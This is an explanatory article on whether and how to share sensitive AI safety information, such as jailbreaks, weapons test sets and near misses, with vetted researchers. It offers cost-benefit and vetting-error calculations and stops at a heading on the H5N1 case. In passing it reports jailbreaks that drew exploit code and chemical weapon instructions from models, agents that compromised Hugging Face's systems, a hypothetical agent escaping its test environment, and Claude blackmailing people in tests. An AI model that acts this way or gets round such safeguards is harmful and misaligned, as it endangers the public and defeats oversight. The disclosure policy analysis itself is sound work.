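# Sharing AI safety information among verified researchers and institutions

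## What restricted sharing among verified researchers is, and the argument for it

Restricted sharing means giving sensitive AI safety information to selected recipients under agreed conditions, instead of publishing or withholding it. Sensitive safety information, such as a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, helps developers reduce the risks of AI but could also help someone cause harm. The recipients may be rival AI companies, university researchers, independent testers or government offices. Before they receive the information, a verifier (a company, a neutral body or a government office) checks their identity, affiliation, purpose and ability to protect it. A person who passes this check to a stated standard is a verified researcher, though the verifier can later withdraw its approval.

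By early 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that also worked on other companies' models. Publishing it immediately would have informed attackers on the same day as the developers who needed to build defences, while keeping it secret would have left competitors open to an attack they did not know about. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic first told researchers at competing companies and universities in confidence, added some defences to its own systems, and then published the technique that April.

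Anthropic gave three reasons for going public. The flaw was hard to fix, and more researchers working on it might find a remedy sooner. The technique was so simple that others would probably discover it soon, if they had not already. And Anthropic judged that the models of the day did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, though later ones might. The third reason is weaker now, because a jailbreak that anyone can copy is more serious when the model behind the safeguards is more capable. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

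### Who holds the knowledge and who lacks it

The companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, know the most about how their own systems fail, but much of this knowledge stays inside the companies. In September 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took actions that independent evaluators would consider problematic. Many of these incidents were not public. The count comes from unnamed sources, and most of the incidents caused no known harm outside the companies.

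A developer lacks the same view of its competitors, and developers' models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. The non-profit FAR.AI ran identical attacks against four frontier models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest.

Outside evaluators and independent researchers often have the opposite problem. They find a flaw and cannot get it to the people who could fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced, among other things, instructions for a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and even he reports that companies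 listen but dispute the severity of a finding and promise no action. Both men have a stake in the complaint, but their list of missing reporting channels is easy to check.

Universities have research skill and independence, but they can usually study a model only from the outside unless its developer chooses to brief them, as Anthropic did in 2024. Startups that train smaller models or build on another company's model face many of the same attackers as larger developers, but generally have fewer safety staff.

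Governments can get access that nobody else gets. OpenAI gave the British government unreleased safeguard prototypes and models without any guardrails, CyberScoop reported, and Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude at different stages of its development. The researchers found a universal jailbreak in Claude, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour rather than a single kind, and Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture in response.

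Governments have lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a finding is. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards), the US government put export controls on both. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried, including several less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response was out of line with the report. Neither was a neutral judge, since Anthropic was assessing its own product and had itself shown Moussouris the report, but there was no common scale that either side could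 cite. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. The FMF is a non-profit through which six large AI developers share safety and security information: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

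### Dual use, information hazards and safety frameworks

The Amazon dispute was about a dual-use capability, meaning one that people can use for benign or harmful purposes. The same scan for weaknesses in code can help a defender repair them or an attacker break in. Safety information is often dual use too. People can use a collection of successful jailbreak prompts to train a filter or to learn how to jailbreak a model.

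An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Correction, the usual remedy for falsehoods, does not make working instructions for causing harm any safer. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) routinely uses the term, and says in *AI-Cyber Workstream* that experts review its publications on AI and cyber threats because of such hazards.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will apply. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual process, in which the developer identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. This outline doesn't need to be confidential. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released a sample framework for a hypothetical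 developer into the public domain, with some sections left as placeholders. The sensitive details are the test questions that show whether a model has crossed a threshold and the attacks that beat a safeguard.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) tried to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The table restates that comparison.

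| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware of safety and security across the field | Containing the damage and repairing it |
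| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Suppose an AI agent escapes from the closed environment where its developer is testing it. Response is the work the developer's engineers do to shut the agent down and trace what it did. If the event meets the criteria in a law, the company must also notify the authority that the law names. This is reporting, and it would not by itself reach other companies. If the escape exploited test software that those companies also run, telling them so is sharing.

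The distinction matters most for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Many fall below any sensible legal threshold for reporting, but researchers can still learn from them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, and that companies will share less in those channels if doing so can trigger a duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum's members are the firms that reporting laws would bind, so one would expect it to take this position. The same reasoning could also be used to keep a reporting law narrower than the public interest requires.

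### From the 2023 commitments to the 2025 agreement

The idea that AI researchers should cooperate on safety is older than the present industry. *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017) discussed a principle calling for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. The academics Conn interviewed liked the principle but doubted that companies and governments would follow it. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included sharing information about managing AI risks with each other, governments and researchers. The same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) with a mandate to build secure channels for sharing such information. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Before its members had a formal agreement, the FMF tested the process by helping to notify researchers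 at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. On 28 March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as narrow in scope and, at that stage, open to members only. A year later, the FMF's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged material including collections of jailbreaks, but gave no figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the FMF to publish how much members use the channel.

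### The argument in six premises

The case for restricted sharing rests on six claims.

1. Some safety knowledge that one organisation holds would reduce risk if others had it.
2. Some of that knowledge would do more harm than good if everyone had it.
3. A verifier can identify recipients who will use it well, at tolerable cost and error.
4. Those recipients will keep it within the group.
5. They will act on it.
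6. The sharing does no greater harm by weakening competition, by excluding people who need the knowledge or by escaping public scrutiny.

If all six hold for a given piece of knowledge, restricted sharing is better than either publishing it or withholding it.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be about 26 per cent sure of all six. The premises are not really independent (a group that chooses its members well will probably also leak less), so the right figure would be higher, but the calculation is still a reason to examine each premise.

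The FAR.AI results are good, though not conclusive, evidence that knowledge in one company could help another (premise 1). A developer may leave its model weakly protected because stronger filters annoy customers, even if it knows how to build them. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 after the Amazon report blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A competitor could know how to build that filter and decide against it for that reason.

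Whether publishing a piece of knowledge would do net harm (premise 2) can change from one year to the next. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives the example of a model jailbroken into finding the software flaw Log4Shell. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

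Checking recipients (premise 3) can go wrong by admitting a person who will misuse the material or by turning away one who would have used it well. A reliable check may also be unavailable. When the June export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

As the group adds organisations, more of them can use the knowledge, but it becomes harder to keep secret (premise 4) because any of them could leak it. A leak may be worse than publication, because it gives attackers the technique while defenders outside the group still do not know about it.

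Action (premise 5) is the easiest premise to take for granted. Anthropic acted on what outsiders told it when it rebuilt its safeguards, but the automated reply to Barton-Cooper is a reminder that information can be delivered without being used. The FMF says that shared information has led to concrete improvements at its members, but it is those members' own association and so not an independent source.

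The side effects (premise 6) could defeat the argument even if everything else worked. Competition authorities would ordinarily want to look at six of the largest companies in an industry exchanging private information. The arrangement also excludes startups and most academics, and gives the public no way to judge what the members know.

### Rival positions

Some people would publish AI safety information by default. When OpenAI released six reports of worrying behaviour by its models in September 2026, it said that decisions about AI need evidence outsiders can examine for themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The security community has long held that defenders gain more than attackers from responsible disclosure of software flaws, and the US government broadly agrees, but this disclosure has usually included a period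 of restricted sharing. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken in reports, told the affected vendors, and published once fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for AI, with a limited embargo followed by publication.

How far the software precedent applies to jailbreaks depends on how quickly developers can fix them. Anthropic concedes that software flaws are generally easier to patch, and Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. If they are right, restricted sharing can last a few months before publication, but if Google is right, an embargo that waits for a fix has no definite end.

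Another position is to rely on mandatory reporting, which has the great advantage of binding companies that would not volunteer information. But the reports go to an authority, and only after an event that meets the reporting criteria. Other developers learn from a report only if the authority passes the lesson on, and an authority that did so selectively would itself be running a restricted-sharing scheme.

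The remaining position is to keep the knowledge secret, which is common in practice but has few public defenders. Competition encourages secrecy, and so does the risk of liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Confidentiality agreements also bind outsiders. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons need its express consent to disclose even flaws that it has already fixed. It is unclear whether someone who finds a technique that also works on a competitor's model may tell the competitor. Secrecy minimises the number of people who could leak a technique, but it does not prevent others from finding it independently, which Anthropic expected to happen with its own discovery in 2024.

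## Which safety information should be shared only with selected recipients

Information counts as sensitive safety information if other organisations could use it to reduce risk but publishing it would do more harm than good. Companies also keep information private because it is worth money or makes them look bad, and an outsider who sees only a refusal to publish cannot easily tell the reason.

### Dangerous, valuable and embarrassing information

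In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm. An enemy hazard arises when an adversary learns something that makes him more dangerous. An intellectual property hazard arises when a firm obtains a rival's know-how and weakens the rival's market position. An embarrassment hazard is the risk of distress or lost reputation when unflattering facts come out. His definition of an information hazard covers harm to anyone, including the company that holds the information. A company can therefore truthfully call a document an information hazard when only its share price is at risk, but justifying restricted sharing requires a risk of harm to other people.

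One document can pose all three hazards. The log of an AI agent's escape from its test environment might contain the exploit the agent used, details of how the company trains its models, and evidence that nobody checked the alarms for two days. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described this kind of overlap in dealings between AI companies and outside evaluators. One person familiar with those dealings said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

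OpenAI, for instance, redacted nonpublic information from a report by the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research. The report covered an attack in which agents running on OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The non-profits stood by their findings. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

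Anthropic has since accepted a partial remedy, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The company can require narrowly defined redactions in METR's reports, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Readers then at least learn that someone who has seen the passage objects to its removal.

Bostrom also sorted hazards by the form of the information, which affects how much a redaction achieves. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and deleting the specifics removes it. An idea hazard lies in the general idea, so a well-prepared reader may not need the specifics. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility among many that are already public, because an adversary would otherwise have to search for it. Clumsy secrecy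 can also draw attention. The dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. However, Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, and he warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

### Seven kinds of safety information

The table sorts what developers know by who would gain from it and who could misuse it.

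| Kind | Who gains | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Working practices, such as procedures for testing and review | Any developer, especially one with few safety staff | Hardly anyone, unless the text describes particular defences |
| Evaluation tools, the software that runs tests on models | Developers, auditors, academics | Attackers looking for weak systems |
| Test questions on weapons | Developers and government testers | People who want weapons knowledge, and developers who train a model to pass |
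| Jailbreaks | Developers of the affected models | Anyone who can copy a prompt |
| Threat intelligence, meaning who is attacking and how | Companies that the same people may target | The attackers, who learn what defenders know |
| Near misses | Developers that run similar systems | Attackers, while the weakness stays open |
| Safety research that also advances capabilities | Safety researchers everywhere | Developers that use it to build stronger models with less care |

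The usual argument about evaluation tools favours openness. *AVISE* (2026), which introduces a framework for testing the security of AI systems, argues that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. It also advises people who use the framework to find a flaw to warn the vendor well before publishing. The argument for openness is much stronger for tools than for flaws, because a testing tool is useful to everybody who runs a system, while an unrepaired weakness in one product is useful mainly to its vendor and to attackers.

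In practice, researchers take few such precautions. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out hacking attacks, of which 27 released their source code or prompts. Only eight of the 54 disclosed a vulnerability, restricted access or gave defenders advice specific to language models. The rate was the same, four in 27, whether or not a paper released its code or prompts. Papers that acknowledged dual use did only modestly better, with seven of 31 taking one of these steps.

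Threat intelligence loses value quickly because attackers change accounts and methods once they know that defenders have spotted them. Publishing it early would mostly warn them, but a public summary does little harm after the affected companies have acted. With a near miss, much of the danger to the public ends when engineers fix the weakness behind it. The remaining risk is mainly to the company, from lawsuits and bad press. A company that still cites public safety as a reason for secrecy should be able to tell an auditor which weakness remains open.

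### A rule for choosing between publishing, sharing and withholding

A company can estimate the expected net benefit of each option as b·G − h·M. G is the share of constructive users the information would reach, and b is the benefit if it reached all of them. M is the added chance that a misuser obtains the information, and h is the harm if one does. Withholding the information scores zero because it adds neither benefit nor harm.

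In this invented example, a company finds a flaw in a widely used safeguard. Publishing it would reach every constructive user and raise the probability that a misuser gets the technique by 0.5. Sharing it with a vetted group would reach 40 per cent of constructive users and raise that probability by 0.05. The benefit b is 100, and the table compares two levels of harm.

| Option | G | M | Value if h = 300 | Value if h = 60 |
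|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 1 | 0.5 | 100 − 150 = −50 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Restricted sharing | 0.4 | 0.05 | 40 − 15 = 25 | 40 − 3 = 37 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can measure h precisely, so it helps to know how far off an estimate can be before the best option changes. Moving from restricted sharing to publication adds 60 of benefit (100 × 0.6) and 0.45h of harm, so publication is better if h is below about 133. Restricted sharing is better than withholding if 0.05h is less than 40, which means h is below 800. Restricted sharing is therefore best between those limits, which are a factor of six apart. But the upper limit depends heavily on how well the group keeps the secret. If M for the group rose from 0.05 to 0.15, restricted sharing at h = 300 would score −5, and the company would do better to withhold the information.

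M must count only access that results from the sharing. If a misuser was going to find the technique next week regardless, publishing it today causes little of the harm that follows. Suppose the estimates of M in the example wrongly included such people, and the true added chance is a fifth as large, 0.1 for publishing and 0.01 for restricted sharing. At h = 300, the scores become 70 for publishing and 37 for restricted sharing, so publishing is the better choice even though the technique is just as dangerous. The same correction applies to G, since a defender who already knows the technique gains nothing from the sharing.

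*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that attackers could get without publication, either by discovering it independently or from one another. Publication therefore matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Among them, a scientific insight helps capable groups that nearly discovered it themselves, code helps the less skilled, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one.

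Researchers have reason to decide separately how widely to share each component of their work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how public posts can influence what AI search engines cite. The paper includes the measurements partly because firms already sell this kind of manipulation, so anyone who wants the know-how can buy it. It omits the templates for generating the content, which would have made manipulation easier for people who had not bought that know-how.

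Researchers also often argue that publishing a result does no harm because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument, because if every group reasons that way, they all publish, and each can truthfully claim that its own decision made no difference. They suggest asking instead which decision one would want the whole field to adopt. That seems right for a company's standing policy or an agreement among several companies. It is harder to accept for a lone researcher who knows that a rival paper will appear within days and cannot stop it, because withholding her result would protect people only until then.

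The rule doesn't account for time. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a company that withholds information can still release it later, but can't take it back once it is released. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait, though the benefit is lost in the meantime. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) treated every release decision as irreversible and judged their materials by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm, which amounts to using a high h in the rule. This is sensible for weapons, where one catastrophe could outweigh many small benefits. Applied to everything, it would keep almost everything secret, because people can nearly always imagine a bad enough outcome.

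### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model whose largest version OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision used arguments from computer security. Grover's developers released their model, which was designed to generate fake news, reasoning that malicious actors could easily build their own and that knowing about an attack helps people defend against it.

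The two authors accept this reasoning for software. Engineers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Where any of these conditions fails, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge is an extreme case, since it does not help anyone build a better bunker.

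Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to patch than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update will stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Detection tools help less than one might hope. When the Grover team used the model's own detector to filter the fake news articles it generated, the articles that got past were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

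The framework counts only effects on security and leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so a finding that publication would harm security is not enough to justify secrecy. Its examples mostly involve people using AI output to deceive others, while much of the information discussed here concerns weaknesses in the AI systems themselves, which are more like software flaws. One factor in the framework is whether somebody can impose a fix centrally. The developer of a hosted model, which users reach over the internet, can change it for everyone at once. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, which users download and run themselves. By the framework's reasoning, the case for publishing flaws is therefore stronger for hosted models (once the developer has fixed them) than for open-weight ones.

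### Four hard cases

A jailbreak may work on many hosted models, but the people who can repair those models work at a handful of companies, so a small group may include most of the constructive users. If restricted sharing in the invented example had a G of 0.9 instead of 0.4, it would score 75 at h = 300 and 87 at h = 60, higher than publication in both cases. The companies can publish the jailbreak once they have a defence.

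Open-weight models make the timing harder, because there may never be a day when most copies are safe. Maple and colleagues tested eight such models and found that jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. They published broad categories of attack and pooled results, but withheld the exact prompts and the identity of the attacks. All the attacks came from published papers, practitioners' reports and submissions, so M was probably small for many of the techniques. Publishing the full results would also have created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, by showing which attacks work best on which systems.

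A biology test set is a collection of questions that developers use to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In an interview published by RAND, a policy research organisation, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra said that her team had found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from capable open-weight models. She also said that getting information out of a model is only a small step, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent. These remaining steps lower the chance that a leaked question leads to an attack, but the worst outcome is severe enough to keep the expected harm high. Guerra favours managed access, which gives legitimate users the best tools and data once someone has defined precisely who those users are. Human genome data is already shared this way.

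Another reason to restrict a test set, even one with harmless questions, is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or because their software collects them with the rest of the web. A good score may then show only that the model has seen the test. Publication therefore reduces b as well as raising M. MLCommons, the body behind the jailbreak benchmark, divides the more than 24,000 prompts per language in its general safety test between a public practice set and a private official one. Because outsiders cannot then check the results themselves, Maple and colleagues want authorised auditors to have access to the stored evidence.

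The rule is harder to apply to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Suppose a team finds a way to detect deception in a model, and the same method shows how to make models more capable. Other developers are the likely misusers, and they could build powerful systems before anyone can control them. Wasil and colleagues argue that indiscriminate sharing favours the least cautious developers and intensifies the race between companies. But sharing the result only with leading developers would give it to the organisations best able to exploit it, so the restriction would do little to reduce misuse. If the team cannot separate the safety finding from the capability gain, university researchers and government testers would be better recipients.

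It is hard to say how much harm such a result does, even in hindsight. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, began as a safety technique and helped make chatbots profitable. Researchers still disagree about whether it did more good than harm. A company that already uses a result to build stronger models has a weak case for calling it too dangerous to share, though it may sincerely believe it is more careful than others. Unless the company can describe the capability gain concretely, publication is the better default.

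A checklist for safe evaluations is an easier case. Its steps might include cutting the test environment off from the internet, using accounts that cannot reach real systems, and naming a person who can stop the test. A criminal gains almost nothing from this. With h at zero, publishing scores 100 in the invented example and restricted sharing scores 40. Restricted sharing would exclude the universities and startups that most need the advice. Detailed descriptions of a particular company's defences are an exception, because knowing how a detection system is designed can help an attacker evade it. The company can remove those descriptions and publish the rest.

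### The dispute over closed-door safety research

Some critics suspect that companies withhold a lot of safety research that is as harmless as that checklist. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS research training programme, calls this safety hoarding and suggests several motives. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe supplier. It may expect stricter laws and hope to comply before its rivals can. It may want to avoid criticism for not using a safety technique that it found but considers too expensive. It may also keep quiet about a problem it hasn't solved because publishing it would look bad.

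There is reasonable evidence that companies keep some safety research to themselves, but much less evidence about why. In a July 2025 account of his time at OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company publishes most of its work relevant to existential risk, but that his experience might not be typical. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

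Commercial motives are easier to document for AI research in general than for safety research. In 2023, Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* relayed a report that Google's researchers would publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products. This does not show that Google treats safety research the same way. The nearest parallel is the self-driving car industry. In a 2025 interview study, Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in that industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

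Defenders of the companies give more ordinary reasons for not publishing. Writing a good paper takes time that researchers could spend on the next model, and many safety improvements are engineering work that seems too minor for a paper. Publishing early findings can cause false alarms. Some researchers also worry that public descriptions of AI misbehaviour will enter the training data of later models and encourage the same behaviour. The essay accepts that ordinary reasons probably account for most unpublished safety work, and it cites two Anthropic researchers who said that staff there can publish fairly freely if they put in the effort. Openness can also bring bad publicity. One reader of the essay complained that newspapers had vilified Claude after Anthropic published reports of the model blackmailing people in tests.

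Lack of time can justify circulating a rough note instead of a finished paper, but not withholding the work entirely. An information hazard is a good reason not to publish a result, but it doesn't justify a company's refusal to share it with verified researchers who could use it, unless those researchers are the people likely to misuse it (as with the interpretability result).

A company that withholds a safety result as too dangerous to share should not be the only judge of that claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on claimed information hazards. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment (keeping AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values), Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but if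 outsiders seldom verify even published safety research, there is even less reason to trust a company's private finding that a result is too dangerous to share. An outside reviewer with access to the withheld material could test that finding directly.

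## What it takes to verify a researcher or an institution

An outside reviewer can decide whether a safety result is too dangerous to publish, but someone still has to decide who may see it. Verification combines six separate questions: who the applicant is, where she works, what she wants the information for, whether she can use it, whether she can protect it, and whether all of this stays true. Good evidence on one question often doesn't help answer the others.

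### Six questions and the evidence for each

| Question | Usual evidence | What the evidence fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Who is she? | Passport, live photograph | What she intends, or who uses her account later |
| Where does she work? | Work email address, letter from the employer | Whether the employer knows about this project |
| What does she want it for? | Project description, signed agreement | Whether the description is true |
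| Can she use it? | Publications, past reports of flaws, professional certificates | Whether she will use it well |
| Can she protect it? | Security training, hardware login key, inspection of her employer's systems | Whether she follows the procedures every day |
| Is all this still true? | Expiry dates, repeat checks, usage logs | What changed since the last check |

Identity is the cheapest thing to verify. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes AI models that answer risky questions only for approved users. Users seeking moderately risky material would verify their identity through a commercial service or ORCID, a registry of researchers, at a one-time cost of under $2 each. The paper claims only that such checks would deter some people and leave a trail for investigators after an incident. For high-risk material, it proposes relying on existing professional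 certifications in handling dangerous information and materials.

If a researcher has an affiliation, the verifier can contact the institution, and the researcher risks their standing there by misusing the access. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends giving verified scientists access to some restricted content under their institution's oversight, with tighter limits on the most dangerous pathogens. According to the paper, neighbouring fields already verify users through their institutions, but nobody has done so systematically for AI and biosecurity.

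No document can prove how an applicant intends to use the information, but a verifier can check whether the project fits her past work and whether she is asking for more than it needs. The verifier can also have her sign an agreement that limits her to a covered use, meaning a purpose for which recipients are allowed to use the information. A dishonest applicant would sign too, so the agreement is useful mainly because it gives the verifier grounds to penalise her if she breaks it.

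Competence raises both the benefit and the potential harm of sharing information. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the people who pass a test of competence are also those with the most to gain from seeing dangerous knowledge. Competence should therefore count as a reason to expect benefit from sharing, but not as a reason to trust the recipient.

The verifier can supply some of the protection itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous biological data in trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where researchers analyse data without taking it away. The operator would require more than a password at login, monitor use continuously and check results before releasing them. This works well for a large dataset but badly for a two-sentence jailbreak, which a researcher can memorise.

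### Checking an institution that vouches for its staff

A company that wants to share safety information with a university or a testing firm can check each staff member itself, or check the institution once and let the institution choose who sees the information. The trusted research environments in the pathogen proposal would do both, using the same data access agreements to approve researchers and institutions.

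An institution needs different checks from a person. The verifier must know who owns it, who inside it decides on access, how it stores the material, whether it will report a departure or a breach, and what it stands to lose if it doesn't. OpenAI gives four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the internal material each needs for its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

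Institutions know their staff far better than an outside verifier does, but they also want the access, which gives them a reason to vouch generously. A good institution can also employ a bad or careless person. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, found that some of the largest risks in giving outside evaluators access to AI models were stolen or carelessly handled credentials, slow withdrawal of access, and users with more privileges than they needed. A background check on an individual would catch none of these risks, which Mreža's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*, a Croatian report on the study, lists ahead of any specific to AI.

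Inspections help, but they cover only what inspectors examine during the visit. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention inspected the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam every three years and found no shortcomings in February 2011. But the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* notes that other laboratories licensed by the same agency to handle dangerous pathogens have accidentally released them.

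### How many errors a good check makes

A stricter check usually admits fewer malicious people but rejects more honest ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the checks catch 95 per cent of them but wrongly reject 10 per cent of the honest applicants. The checks would then admit two or three malicious applicants and reject 995 honest ones.

| | Malicious (50) | Honest (9,950) |
|---|---|---|
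| Approved | 2.5 | 8,955 |
| Refused | 47.5 | 995 |

On average, two or three malicious applicants pass the checks. The checks refuse about 21 honest applicants for each malicious one they catch, so a refusal is weak evidence that the applicant meant harm.

One malicious reader can send a collection of jailbreaks to thousands of others, and withdrawing his approval afterwards won't retrieve the copies. The important figure is therefore the chance that at least one malicious applicant gets in. If each of the 50 malicious applicants independently has a 5 per cent chance of being approved, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. To have even odds of admitting none of them, the checks would need a 98.6 per cent chance of catching each one. A mistaken approval does less harm when it gives access to a hosted model, because the company can watch what each user does and cut off an abuser.

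In the earlier invented example, sharing with a vetted group added 0.05 to the chance that a misuser got the technique. If checks catch 95 per cent of malicious applicants, a single malicious applicant is enough to create that risk, and a scheme open to anyone will attract more than one. For the most dangerous documents, inviting a few known recipients may therefore do more good than improving the checks on many strangers.

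Refused applicants can also try again. Someone who makes ten independent attempts under ten false names has a 40 per cent chance of getting past a check that catches him 95 per cent of the time. Identity checks are worth having because they make such repeat attempts harder, even though they don't reveal an applicant's intent.

The 995 wrongful refusals matter more for diffusion, the spread of a practice from the organisation that developed it to others that use it. Losing a tenth of the honest applicants might be tolerable if the refusals fell evenly. But suppose that 1,500 of the honest applicants have no large employer to vouch for them, and that 800 of the refusals fall on this group. The scheme then shuts out 53 per cent of them and about 2 per cent of the other honest applicants. A defensive technique would reach nearly every big laboratory but miss most of the small ones.

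Real verifiers don't know their own error rates. They hear mostly about wrongful rejections, because honest people who are turned away can complain, while malicious people who get through keep quiet.

### The H5N1 influenza case of 2011–12

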